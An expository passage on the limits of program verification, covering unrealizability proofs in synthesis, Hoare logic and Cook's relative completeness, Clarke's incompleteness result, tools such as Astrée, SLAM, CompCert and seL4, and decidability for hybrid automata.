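Caulfield and colleagues also considered specifications in linear arithmetic, where the synthesiser has to find the coefficients a, b, c and d of a candidate such as f(x, y, z) = ax + by + cz + d. This problem is decidable over the real numbers, but it requires Tarski's method rather than a method for linear statements, because ax multiplies an unknown coefficient by a variable.

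They say that the problem is also decidable for whole numbers, by Presburger's method, but the same multiplication makes it undecidable. The difference f(1, 0, 0) − f(0, 0, 0) is the coefficient a. Replacing the 1 with this difference gives a², and replacing it with a² gives a³. The other two arguments give b³ and c³ in the same way. The specification can then require that the three cubes add up to 114. It contains only additions, subtractions and uses of f, but a solution exists exactly when 114 is a sum of three cubes. Products such as ab can be formed just as easily, so this method can express any polynomial equation, with one coefficient for each unknown. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem therefore means that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists.

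The whole-number problem remains undecidable even if f can contain any number of conditionals, a case that Caulfield and colleagues also left open. The specification can require that increasing x by 1 always changes f by the same amount, and likewise for y and z. Only functions of the form ax + by + cz + d do this, so the earlier argument still applies. However, the argument needs specifications that apply f to several different inputs, and many synthesis tools accept only those that apply it to one.

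### Proving that no program exists

If a synthesiser has run for an hour without finding a program, its grammar may not contain a solution. Hu and colleagues built a tool, NAY, that tries to prove that the grammar contains none. In one of their examples, the program has to compute 2x + 2, and the candidates are 0, 3x, 6x and so on. For x = 1, the required output is 4, but every candidate returns a multiple of 3, so this input rules out all of the infinitely many candidates.

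NAY finds such sets of possible outputs automatically. The grammar here has two rules, "0 is an expression" and "adding x + x + x to an expression gives an expression". For x = 1, the set of outputs must therefore contain 0, and 3 more than each of its members. For grammars that use only linear arithmetic, with or without conditionals, Hu and colleagues show how to calculate the exact set of outputs on any finite list of examples. This makes it decidable whether such a grammar contains an expression that is correct on every example in the list. But an unrealizable specification can still have a solution for every finite list of examples. One such specification is the task of making x equal to y without copying it, on which the counterexample method runs forever. NAY's method never finds a proof that such a specification is unrealizable.

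Hu and colleagues tested NAY on 132 benchmarks made from problems in a synthesis competition. In many of them, the grammar allows one fewer addition or conditional than a solution needs, but still allows infinitely many expressions. An earlier tool, NOPE, proved 59 of the benchmarks unrealizable. NAY proved 70 with its two methods combined, including 11 that NOPE could not. NAY's exact method handled much larger grammars than NOPE did but could handle at most four examples at a time, whereas some of NOPE's proofs needed seven to nine. Three of the benchmarks from NOPE's original evaluation had solutions, so Hu and colleagues tightened those grammars.

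Proofs of this kind can also show that a program is as simple as possible. Any expression built from x, y, 0 and 1 using only addition has the form ax + by + c. To give the larger of x and y on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must be x + y, which is wrong on (1, 1). So at least one conditional is needed, and the program that the counterexamples led to uses only one.

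## Proving programs correct by rules, and what the rules cannot reach (1967 to 2019)

A programmer who does not derive a program from its specification has to prove it correct afterwards. In the late 1960s, the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare set out rules for doing this piece by piece, so that the proof follows the structure of the program.

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, drew programs as flowcharts and attached a statement about the variables to each arrow, meant to be true whenever the program passes along it. One can then check each box separately by showing that if the statement on the arrow leading in is true, the statement on the arrow leading out is true as well. If every box passes and the statement at the entrance is true, the statement at the exit is true whenever the program gets there. Floyd traced the idea to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

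In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted Floyd's method to program texts. The basic unit is a triple, now usually written {P} S {Q}, which consists of a precondition P, a program S and a postcondition Q. It means that if P is true when S starts, and S stops, then Q is true at the end. A triple therefore expresses partial correctness. Hoare's rules for proving triples are:

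- Q is true after "x := e" (set x to e) if Q with e in place of x was true before.
- From {P} S {R} and {R} T {Q}, one may conclude {P} S; T {Q}, where "S; T" means S followed by T.
- In a proved triple, one may replace P by any statement that implies it, and Q by any statement that it implies. This is the rule of consequence.
- From {I and B} S {I}, one may conclude {I} while B do S {I and not B}.

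The statement I in the last rule is the loop's invariant.

### Adding up odd numbers

The first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² = 9). The following program computes this sum. All its variables are whole numbers from 0 upwards.

s := 0; i := 0; while i ≠ n do (s := s + 2i + 1; i := i + 1)

The triple to prove is {true} program {s = n²}, and a suitable invariant is s = i².

1. Work backwards through the body of the loop. For s = i² to be true after "i := i + 1", s = (i + 1)² must be true before it. For that to be true after "s := s + 2i + 1", s + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)² must be true before it. This follows from s = i², because (i + 1)² = i² + 2i + 1. So the body preserves the invariant.
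2. By the loop rule, if s = i² is true when the loop starts, then s = i² and i = n are both true when it stops. Together they imply s = n².
3. For s = i² to be true after "s := 0; i := 0", 0 = 0² must be true beforehand, and it is.
4. Joining the two parts proves the triple.

Only choosing the invariant takes any thought. "s is a perfect square" is also true at the start of every round, but the loop rule can't use it. If s is 4 and i is 0, one round changes s to 5, which is not a square. The program never reaches that state, but the rule requires the loop body to preserve the invariant from every state where the invariant and the loop condition hold. "s is at least 0" meets this requirement but is too weak to imply s = n².

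Once someone has supplied the invariant, the rest of the proof consists of making substitutions and proving a short list of arithmetic statements. Floyd saw that this could be automated. The programmer would annotate the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a machine would fill in the other annotations and try to prove the arithmetic statements.

The proof also covers some computers that can store integers only up to a certain size. Hoare pointed out that basic laws such as x(y + z) = xy + xz hold under several ways of handling results that are too large to store, including discarding the excess. The formula for (i + 1)² follows from these laws, so the program still ends with s = n² on such a computer, provided that n² means the result that computer gets when it multiplies n by n.

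None of this shows that the program stops. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. Its triple has no precondition and is true even when y is 0, although *Ten Years of Hoare's Logic*, Apt's 1981 survey, notes that the program does not terminate in that case. To prove termination, Floyd looked for a quantity that gets smaller at every step but cannot do so forever. In the program for odd numbers, n − i gets smaller in each round, and it never falls below 0 because i ≤ n is also an invariant. The quantity can also be a pair of numbers, compared by the first member and, if those are equal, by the second. Then (3, 0) may be followed by (2, 1000000), but the sequence still has to end.

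### True triples without a proof

Hoare's paper begins by calling programming an exact science, on the grounds that deduction alone can in principle establish all of a program's properties from its text. But no single system of checkable proofs can establish all the properties of every program that works on whole numbers of unlimited size.

The triple {true} A {false} shows why. No state satisfies "false", so the triple is true exactly when A never stops, whatever its variables contain at the start. A can be restricted to one particular input by having it first set its variables to that input. If a sound system could prove every true triple, a machine could detect every program that never stops by searching through all proofs, which would solve the halting problem. As Apt notes, restricting the assertions (the statements used in triples) doesn't help, because this argument uses only "true"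 and "false".

Another, simpler reason is that a complete system for triples would have to prove every truth of arithmetic, because if S is a program that does nothing, {true} S {p} is true exactly when p is true. The difficulty in this case comes from arithmetic alone, which leaves open whether the rules for assignments and loops add any incompleteness of their own.

### Cook's answer

Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, proved that Hoare's rules for a small programming language can derive every true triple if every truth of arithmetic is available to them. Arithmetic enters Hoare's system only through the rule of consequence, which relies on statements of the form "P implies R". Cook allowed the rule to use any such statement that is true, whether or not anyone can prove it. The textbook chapter *Completeness of the Hoare rules* compares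 this to consulting an oracle during the proof, and explains that the system is therefore called relatively complete.

The main task in proving the theorem is to show that every loop has a suitable invariant. Suppose that {P} loop {Q} is true. Let W be the loop's weakest precondition for Q, which is true in exactly those states from which the loop either runs forever or stops with Q true. Then W is a suitable invariant:

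- P implies W, because the triple is true.
- If W and the loop condition are both true, then W is still true after one round, because what remains is a run of the same loop.
- If W is true and the loop condition is false, the loop stops at once, so Q is true.

For the program that adds odd numbers, W is "s = i² or i > n". If i is greater than n, it will never equal n, so the loop runs forever. Otherwise the loop adds n² − i² to s, which gives n² only if s was i². Cook's own proof works forwards from P instead, and its invariant describes the states that the loop reaches, here "s = i² and i ≤ n". Any invariant that proves the triple must follow from Cook's and imply W. The invariant s = i² lies between the two and is simpler than either.

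We still need to write W in arithmetic. W is true exactly when Q is true at the end of every finite sequence of states that starts with the current one, follows the loop round by round, and ends with the loop condition false. Gödel's β function lets us encode such a sequence as two numbers, as it did for runs that stop.

This can't always be done with addition alone. Suppose that after the loop above, a second loop starts with t = 0 and adds n to t, n times. Both loops only add, and the postcondition s = t is a statement of linear arithmetic. But the proof needs an assertion between the loops that allows s = n² for every n, because the first loop produces that value, and excludes any other value of s, because the second loop would then end with s ≠ t. The assertion therefore has to express s = n², which linear arithmetic can't do, since otherwise it would be undecidable. The triple is true,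 but Hoare's rules cannot prove it with linear assertions, even if all the truths of linear arithmetic are available.

Cook's theorem therefore requires an assertion language that can express what programs do. Apt reports a theorem by De Millo, Lipton and Snyder that a language can do this only if either one can define the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, or each program can pass through only a limited number of states, however it starts.

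Cook's theorem places the whole difficulty in arithmetic. Someone who can't prove a correct program correct lacks an invariant or the proof of an arithmetical statement, rather than a better rule for loops. The theorem does not help to find the invariant or the proof. An example is the program that searches for three cubes that add up to 114, with the postcondition "false". For this loop, W means "the search never stops from here", and showing that W is true at the start is the open problem in number theory.

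David Harel proved a similar theorem for total correctness. His rule replaces the ordinary invariant with a statement that has an extra variable k and can mean "the loop will stop after exactly k more rounds, with Q true". Apt explains that some structures satisfy all the same first-order statements as the whole numbers but also contain infinitely large "numbers". A program that subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 never stops if it starts from one of these. A system that had to be sound for these structures too could not even prove that a countdown ends, so Harel's theorem requires k to be an ordinary whole number.

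### Languages that are too rich

Cook's language had no recursion, meaning that no procedure (a named piece of program that other parts can run) could call itself. Gorelick soon extended the theorem to recursive procedures. But in 1977, Clarke, in *Programming Language Constructs for Which It Is Impossible to Obtain Good Hoare-like Axiom Systems*, proved that no sound and relatively complete system exists for a language with all of the following features:

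- procedures can call themselves
- a procedure can receive another procedure as a parameter
- a procedure can contain procedures of its own
- procedures can use variables declared outside them
- a name in a procedure keeps the meaning it had where the procedure was declared, even if it means something else where the procedure is called

Algol 60 and Pascal, two influential languages of the time, had all five.

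Clarke's proof uses programs whose variables can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1. An algorithm can then decide every assertion by trying all the values, and the assertion language can express everything that Cook's theorem requires. A relatively complete system therefore needs no oracle, and a machine could use it to confirm, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. This is consistent for programs with only loops, which have finitely many states, and for programs with ordinary recursion, because halting is decidable in both cases. But with all five features the halting problem is undecidable even for variables with two values, so no relatively complete system can exist.

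The reason is that unfinished procedure calls pile up in a stack of unlimited height, and each call has its own variables. Normally a program can return to an older call only by finishing the newer ones. But a procedure passed as a parameter can reach the variables of the older call in which it was declared while the newer calls are still unfinished. Clarke used this to turn the stack into a queue, in which the program adds values at one end and removes them from the other. A machine with a queue can do whatever a Turing machine can, because it can go through its whole memory by moving values from the front to the back.

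Changing any one of the five features makes a relatively complete system possible again, as long as two names never refer to the same variable. Clarke proved a similar negative result for recursion combined with coroutines, which are routines that take turns running. Each routine has its own stack, and two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape.

Clarke's theorem depends on what assertions can refer to. For coroutines, Clarke thought that assertions about the whole stack of calls would probably restore completeness, but objected that recursion is supposed to spare programmers from thinking about the stack. *Reasoning about call-by-value* (2019) points out that the positive results of Cook, Gorelick and Clarke all assume that a call passes the text of its arguments, whereas most languages now pass their values. It argues that nobody had yet given a sound and relatively complete system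 for a language that combines passing by value with mutually recursive procedures and local variables.

### Assertions that no algorithm can evaluate

In the loop for odd numbers, a computer could easily test in each round whether s = i². Apt, Bergstra and Meertens (1979) proved in *Recursive Assertions Are Not Enough* that some correct programs need assertions that no algorithm can test. Their example has two parts that run one after the other. The version below uses programs run on their own text.

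Let X be the set of programs that return 0 when run on their own text, and Y the set of those that return 1. Given a number m, the first part of the program runs all programs side by side until it has found m members of X. It then sets p to the last one found and resets every other variable to 0. The second part runs p on p and stops only if the result is 1. Since p is in X, the result is 0, so the second part never stops. The postcondition "false" is therefore correct.

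A proof needs an assertion R about p that is true between the two parts. R must be true of every program in X, because the first part can produce any of them. It must be false of every program in Y, because the second part would stop on those. Suppose a program d could evaluate R, returning 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If d returns 1 on its own text, then d is in Y, so R is false of d and d should have returned 0. If d returns 0 on its own text, then d is in X, so R is true of d and d should have returned 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can evaluate R.

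But the proof is easy, because R can be "p returns 0 on its own text", which arithmetic can express. An assertion that no algorithm can evaluate can still be simple to state and reason about. Apt and colleagues were concerned with "assert" statements, which programmers insert to make a program report an error if a condition is false. That condition has to be computable, so it can't always be the one a proof needs.

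Apt and colleagues also proved that semi-decidable assertions are enough whenever the precondition and postcondition are semi-decidable. Decidable assertions are enough if the program may record some of its history in an extra variable. In the example, if the first part keeps m instead of resetting it, R can be "p is the mth program that the search finds", which one can check by repeating the search.

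In 2001, Blass and Gurevich's *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* showed that the same thing can happen with a single loop and a single starting state. The loop contains no other loops, and its three variables all start at 0. Its only arithmetical operations are adding 1, doubling, and halving with rounding down, all of which linear arithmetic can define. The loop never stops, so the postcondition "false" is again correct, but no algorithm can evaluate any invariant that proves it.

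The loop imitates a Turing machine. The variable x holds the number of the machine's state, and y and z hold the two halves of its tape, read as binary numbers. Halving one and doubling the other moves the machine by one square. An invariant must be true in every state that the loop reaches and false in every state from which the loop would eventually stop. Blass and Gurevich designed the machine so that no algorithm can separate these two kinds of state. The machine runs forever, passing through codes for all the sentences provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but it would stop if it started from the code of a sentence refutable from those axioms.

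An algorithm can evaluate any statement of linear arithmetic for given values of its variables, so no such statement can be the invariant, even though linear arithmetic can describe each step of the loop. A tool that tries only invariants it can evaluate will never prove this loop correct. But "the loop reaches this state from x = y = z = 0" is an invariant, and full arithmetic can express it.

### A complete system for addition

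With linear assertions, an algorithm can check every use of the rule of consequence without an oracle. Bergstra and Tucker proved that even with these assertions, no algorithm can decide which triples Hoare's rules prove for programs that only add. Such an algorithm could decide whether the rules prove "if p stops on its own text, it returns 0", and would therefore separate the sets X and Y, which no algorithm can do. It would answer "yes" for every program in X, because the rules can prove the result of any run that stops, and "no" for every program in Y, because the rules are sound.

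A less powerful programming language can have a sound and complete proof system. Cherniavsky and Kamin (1979), in *A complete and consistent Hoare axiomatics for a simple programming language*, gave one for certain programs with loops over addition. Partial correctness must be decidable for these programs, because an algorithm can search for a proof of correctness while also running the program on one input after another to look for a failure, and one of the two searches will succeed. The programs therefore can't multiply, even with a loop that adds y to z, x times. If they could, the same algorithm would decide Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do.

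## What verification tools give up (1977 to 2018)

Few programmers can work in a language that can't express multiplication. A tool that checks ordinary programs has to give up something else, since no algorithm stops with the right answer for every program. It can raise false alarms, miss errors, run forever on some programs, refuse programs that use certain features, or require a person to supply the part of the proof it can't find. Most tools combine several of these limitations.

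### Intervals instead of numbers

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a method that accepts false alarms. It runs a program once on a rough description of all possible inputs, instead of running it on each one. The description might give only the sign of each variable, or an interval that contains its value. If x lies between 0 and 10 and y between 2 and 3, then x + y lies between 2 and 13. If the description of the states at some point in the program excludes an error, that error cannot happen there.

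The following program is safe for every x between 0 and 10, but interval analysis raises an alarm:

y := x; z := x − y; w := 1/(z + 1)

The intervals for x and y both run from 0 to 10 but don't record that x and y are equal. The analysis therefore puts z between −10 and 10, and z + 1 between −9 and 11. That interval contains 0, so the tool warns of a division by zero. But z is always 0, so the program divides by 1. An analysis that also tracks differences between pairs of variables avoids this false alarm, but it takes more time and memory and will still raise false alarms on other safe programs.

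In the loop "i := 0; while i < 100 do i := i + 1", the interval for i grows from 0–0 to 0–1, then to 0–2, and so on. For a loop without a limit, this would never end. If an end of the interval keeps growing, the Cousots' widening method replaces it with infinity, which here leaves "i is at least 0". A second pass then recovers some precision. The body runs only when i is at most 99, so i never exceeds 100. The tool has found the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 without help. For the program that adds odd numbers, the same method finds only that s and i are at least 0, which is too weak to prove s = n².

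### Flight software

The best-known tool of this kind is Astrée, which a Paris group began in 2001. It looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as divisions by zero and numbers too large to store. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives undecidability as the reason for accepting occasional false alarms. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms for 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and an engineer would have to investigate each one.

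Astrée's designers reduced the number of false alarms by specialising in control software and excluding recursion and dynamic memory allocation (requests for more memory while the program runs). In November 2003 the tool proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes and produced no false alarms. Analysing the A380's flight control code took 14 hours, again with no false alarms, according to IEEE CSS (2019).

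Reaching zero alarms can take work. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes a program of about 200,000 lines for which the first run gave 467 alarms. Adjusting some general settings reduced the total to 327. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. Neighbouring entries in the table the engineers examined always differ by more than 1, but Astrée's analysis had not preserved the information about which two entries were being compared. The engineers set it to analyse each position in the table separately, and the total fell to 11.

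One of the 11 alarms was genuine. The program added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a variable that can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard doesn't specify what should happen. The engineers eventually removed all the false alarms. They also pointed out that a program without run-time errors can still be unsafe, because it can give the wrong commands.

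### Finding an assertion and checking one

No tool can achieve this precision for every program. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's theorem for such tools in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They start from a fixed set of assertions, such as all possible intervals for a program's output. An analyser takes a program and returns an assertion from the set. A verifier takes a program and an assertion and returns "true" or "don't know". Both must always stop.

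A sound analyser returns only assertions that are true of the program. It is also precise if the assertion it returns implies every true assertion in the set it chooses from. A sound verifier is precise if it confirms every true assertion in the set. Cousot and colleagues proved that, for assertions about what programs compute, sound and precise tools exist only for trivial sets, in which each assertion is true of all programs or of none. They assume that an algorithm can check whether one assertion implies another. A sound and precise analyser would then make it possible to decide whether a program satisfies any given assertion in the set, by checking whether the returned assertion implies it. By Rice's theorem, this is possible only if the given assertion is trivial.

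An analyser can always serve as a verifier, because one can check whether its result implies the assertion. If the set of assertions is finite, a verifier can also serve as an analyser, provided that it meets some reasonable conditions, such as confirming "A and B" whenever it confirms A and B separately. One submits every assertion to the verifier and returns the strongest one that it confirms.

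This can fail when the set of assertions is infinite. An example is the set containing "stops on input 0 within n steps" for each n, together with one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for at most n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps if the program stops and the always-true assertion if it doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. The verifier is sound and precise, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of steps a program takes is not part of what it computes.

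Cousot and colleagues state the result for every infinite set of assertions, but their proof covers only this set, and the result is false for some others. One exception is the set of assertions "the program's text has at most n characters". One can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the verifier confirms an assertion, which their conditions guarantee it will eventually do.

### Errors within a limited number of steps

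Bounded model checking avoids false alarms but can miss errors. The user chooses a number of steps, and the tool writes a formula that has a solution exactly when some input leads to an error within that many steps. Any solution that a solver finds gives an input that causes an error.

Checking a program up to a step limit can cover far more than testing. Symons and Horner (2019) calculate in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, paths. That is too many to test, but one formula describes them all, and solvers can often handle it without trying each path. The tool finds no errors beyond the limit. The 64-bit program that searches for positive solutions of x² = 2y² wrongly stops at x = y = 2³², and a checker with a limit of a million steps would miss this.

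Microsoft's tool for checking device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers, has no such limit but may run forever. Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani began building it, under the name SLAM, around 2000. It checks rules such as "never release a lock that you don't hold". Suppose a driver does the following:

if x > 0 then acquire the lock; read the data; if x > 0 then release the lock

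SLAM first ignores x and lets each condition go either way. It finds a path that skips the first command and carries out the last, which breaks the rule. It then checks whether the real program can follow this path and finds that it can't, because x would have to be both positive and not positive. SLAM therefore adds a true-or-false variable for "x > 0", searches again and finds no error.

Each simplified program has only true-or-false variables, so an algorithm can search it completely. But for some loops, every round requires another fact, such as i = 1, then i = 2, so the process never ends. Microsoft made SLAM part of its Static Driver Verifier, which it distributes to companies that write drivers.

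### Quantities that decrease

A driver that never finishes can freeze a computer. To rule this out, a termination prover searches for a quantity that falls in every round and cannot fall forever, as Floyd suggested. It usually tries only simple ones, such as sums of fixed multiples of the variables, and can therefore fail on a short loop that always stops:

while x > 0 do (x := x + y; y := y − 1)

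If x and y start at 5 and 2, x rises to 8 before it falls. The variable y always falls but has no lower limit. No sum of fixed multiples of x and y works either.

In 2006, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a prover that can combine several quantities. Between any two rounds of this loop, consecutive or not, either y has fallen from a value of at least 0 or x has fallen from a value above 0. If the loop ran forever, Ramsey's theorem would give an infinite series of rounds in which the same one of these drops occurs every time, which is impossible. Terminator handled Windows driver code of more than 20,000 lines.

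A prover of this kind fails on the Collatz program because n can rise, for example from 7 to 3 · 7 + 1 = 22. If the program always stops, the number of remaining rounds is a quantity that falls every round, but proving that this number is always finite means proving the Collatz conjecture.

### Proofs from someone else

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it obeys certain rules, for example about memory. For the loop that counts to 100, the proof could contain the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100, and the recipient's checker would only have to confirm that the loop preserves it, instead of finding a proof itself. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the recipient needs to trust the checker but not the supplier. The checker rejects a program that comes without a proof, even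 if the program is safe.

Leroy's own project was CompCert, a compiler that translates most of C into a processor's instructions. If a compiler is faulty, properties that a tool like Astrée has proved about the C source may not hold for the compiled program. Leroy proved that if CompCert produces a translation, and the original program performs no undefined operation, the translation behaves as the original does. CompCert may instead report an error and produce nothing. Leroy points out that a compiler that always did this would satisfy the theorem but be useless.

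For some steps, CompCert uses unverified code and then has a verified program compare the result with the original. Since no algorithm can tell in general whether two programs behave alike, this validator must reject some correct translations. The proof did not originally cover the part that reads C files, or the final assembling and linking. It was written in Coq, a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof while a person guides it. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) puts the total by 2011 at 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* puts it in 2018 at about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years.

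An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error there can affect everything else. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that a small kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly meets its specification. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel. It is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

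Much of the work went into invariants, as one would expect from Cook's theorem. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150, which took 80% of the effort in the first of the proof's two stages. Earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. The proof also established that every request to the kernel finishes, although no algorithm can establish this for all programs.

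### The dispute over program proofs

Thirty years before seL4, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that such proofs would never make programs as trustworthy as theorems. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another, simplifying it and using the result, which brings mistakes to light. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. They added that real specifications are also long and complicated, and that real programs keep changing.

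They were right about the readers. The seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 pages, and in November 2026 *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof about the code of the messaging service Signal. The usual reply is that a small, well-studied program checks every step more reliably than readers would, but that program can contain mistakes too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's proof checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can check the same proof several times.

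Klein and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't show that the specification describes what users want. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the C code in the same notation, and easier to reason about. Changes sometimes took as much work as the critics feared. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, while small local changes took little effort. Proofcraft (2026) reports that it wasn't until June 2026 that it completed the proof for the kernel's largest new feature, which supports systems that mix critical and less critical tasks.

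The strongest reply is the track record of verified programs. Researchers who tested C compilers on randomly generated programs found translation errors in every compiler except CompCert's development version of early 2011, which they tested for six CPU-years. They had found six such errors in an earlier version, all in its unverified front end. Lipton's own blog quoted their result in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009, though defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code around it.

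The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof is about symbols and an abstract machine, so only observation can show whether the physical machine running a program behaves as the proof assumes. He therefore rejected Hoare's view that deduction alone can establish what a program will do when it runs. Many computer scientists replied that they had never claimed certainty about hardware, and that engineers also calculate with a model of a bridge rather than the bridge itself.

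Fetzer was right on the central point, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* accepts it. A cosmic ray that changes the memory can make the kernel fail despite the proof. The document lists other possible causes of failure, including errors in about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* explains that on some processors the proofs also cover the compiled code, so the compiler is no longer on the list for those. The proof that secrets do not leak relies on an assumption known to be false, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape. The model leaves out timing, so the proof does not cover a program that learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

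Both objections would stand even if the halting problem were decidable. Symons and Horner, however, argue from logic that no software that has to implement arithmetic can be completely verified. Their conclusion is too strong, because some of this software can be verified even though no algorithm can verify all of it. The program that adds odd numbers implements arithmetic, and its proof takes four steps.

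## Controllers and planners that act in the physical world (1991 to 2026)

Unlike a program that adds odd numbers, which handles only whole numbers, a thermostat or a car's braking system must also handle quantities that keep changing while its program waits. The standard model of such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has finitely many modes, rules for how each quantity changes in each mode, and rules for when the system may switch modes and which quantities it then resets.

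A thermostat has two modes. While the heater is on, the temperature rises by 2 to 4 degrees an hour, and the heater switches off at 22 degrees. While the heater is off, the temperature falls by 1 to 3 degrees an hour, and the heater switches on again at 18 degrees. A specification might require that the heater never stay on for more than two hours at a time. The thermostat meets it, because rising 4 degrees at 2 or more degrees an hour takes at most two hours. The general problem is to decide whether a given hybrid automaton, such as this thermostat, can ever reach a given bad state.

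In the early 1990s, Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that an algorithm can determine which states are reachable in a timed automaton, where every quantity is a clock. All clocks run at the same rate, and the automaton can reset them to zero or compare them with fixed whole numbers. Clocks have infinitely many possible readings, but only three things affect what can happen next: the whole part of each reading (up to the largest number in the rules), whether there is a fractional part, and the order of the fractional parts. For example, if two clocks read 0.3 and 0.7, the second will reach 1 first, and the same is true if they read 0.1 and 0.2. That leaves finitely many cases, which an algorithm can search. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but probably exponential time.

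In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) extended this to initialised rectangular automata. Each quantity may change at any rate within a fixed interval, but the automaton must reset the quantity whenever that interval changes, and may never compare two quantities. The thermostat qualifies because it switches at exactly 22 or 18 degrees, so resetting the temperature to that value leaves it unchanged. To decide such a case, the algorithm replaces the temperature with its lowest and highest possible values. While the heater is on, these rise at exactly 2 and 4 degrees an hour, so dividing them by 2 and 4 respectively turns them into clocks.

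### One stopwatch is enough

A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and resume without resetting, for instance to record how long a heater has been on in total. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding one stopwatch to timed automata makes the problem undecidable. Adding one clock that runs at a different rate has the same effect if the automaton can compare it with the others.

The proof uses two clocks, c and d, to represent the counters of a two-counter machine. A clock reading of 2^(1−u) represents a count of u, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to readings of 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Because clocks never stop, the proof uses only their readings at the start of each four-second round. Every clock returns to 0 when it reaches 4, so it shows the same reading again after a full round. A counter is 0 exactly when its clock reads 2 at the start of a round.

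Subtracting 1 from a counter means doubling its clock's reading, x. A stopwatch z can do this for clock c in three rounds:

1. Reset z at the moment c returns to 0. At the end of the round, both read x.
2. Pause z at the start of the round and restart it when c returns to 0. There are then x seconds left, so z ends the round at 2x.
3. Reset c at the moment z returns to 0. At the end of the round, both read 2x.

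To add 1, the automaton halves the reading of clock x. It resets a spare clock at an arbitrary moment, doubles that clock's reading, and continues only if the result equals x. It tests this by requiring both clocks to return to 0 at the same instant. Most choices of moment fail this test, but the question is only whether some run reaches the bad state. If the bad state stands for the machine's last instruction, the automaton can reach it if and only if the machine stops.

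No clock reading in this proof exceeds 4. The unlimited memory comes from ever smaller differences between readings, and a count of 50 already requires a clock accurate to within about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. No real controller is that accurate, but Henzinger and Raskin (2000) proved that the problem for rectangular automata stays undecidable even in an imprecise model that cannot distinguish between sufficiently similar runs.

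### Answers with a margin

Imprecision does help if everything is also bounded. Models of vehicles often contain sines, exponentials and differential equations, which Tarski's method for the real numbers doesn't cover. Sines alone bring back whole numbers, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is whole. Asking whether some real x, y and z satisfy sin(πx) = sin(πy) = sin(πz) = 0 and x³ + y³ + z³ = 114 is therefore the same as asking whether 114 is the sum of three whole-number cubes, which is an open problem.

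*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) restricts every variable to a bounded interval and lets the user choose any positive margin δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies a version of this method to hybrid automata, in which the algorithm weakens each condition "t ≥ 0" to "t ≥ −δ". It then returns either "false", which is always correct for the original statement, or "true within δ", which guarantees only the weakened one. If the original statement is false and the weakened one is true, the algorithm may return either answer.

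To test whether some x between 0 and 10 has f(x) ≥ 0, the algorithm can cut the interval into pieces so short that f changes by less than δ/2 within each. It then calculates f at one point of each piece, with an error below δ/4. If any result is above −3δ/4, it answers "true within δ"; otherwise, it answers "false". This works whenever one can calculate how short the pieces must be. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) lists polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations among the functions that qualify.

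The answer is useless for the question about cubes. With a margin of 0.001 and numbers up to 200, the algorithm may answer "true within δ" because x = 199.999908333, y = −200 and z = 5 almost satisfy every condition.

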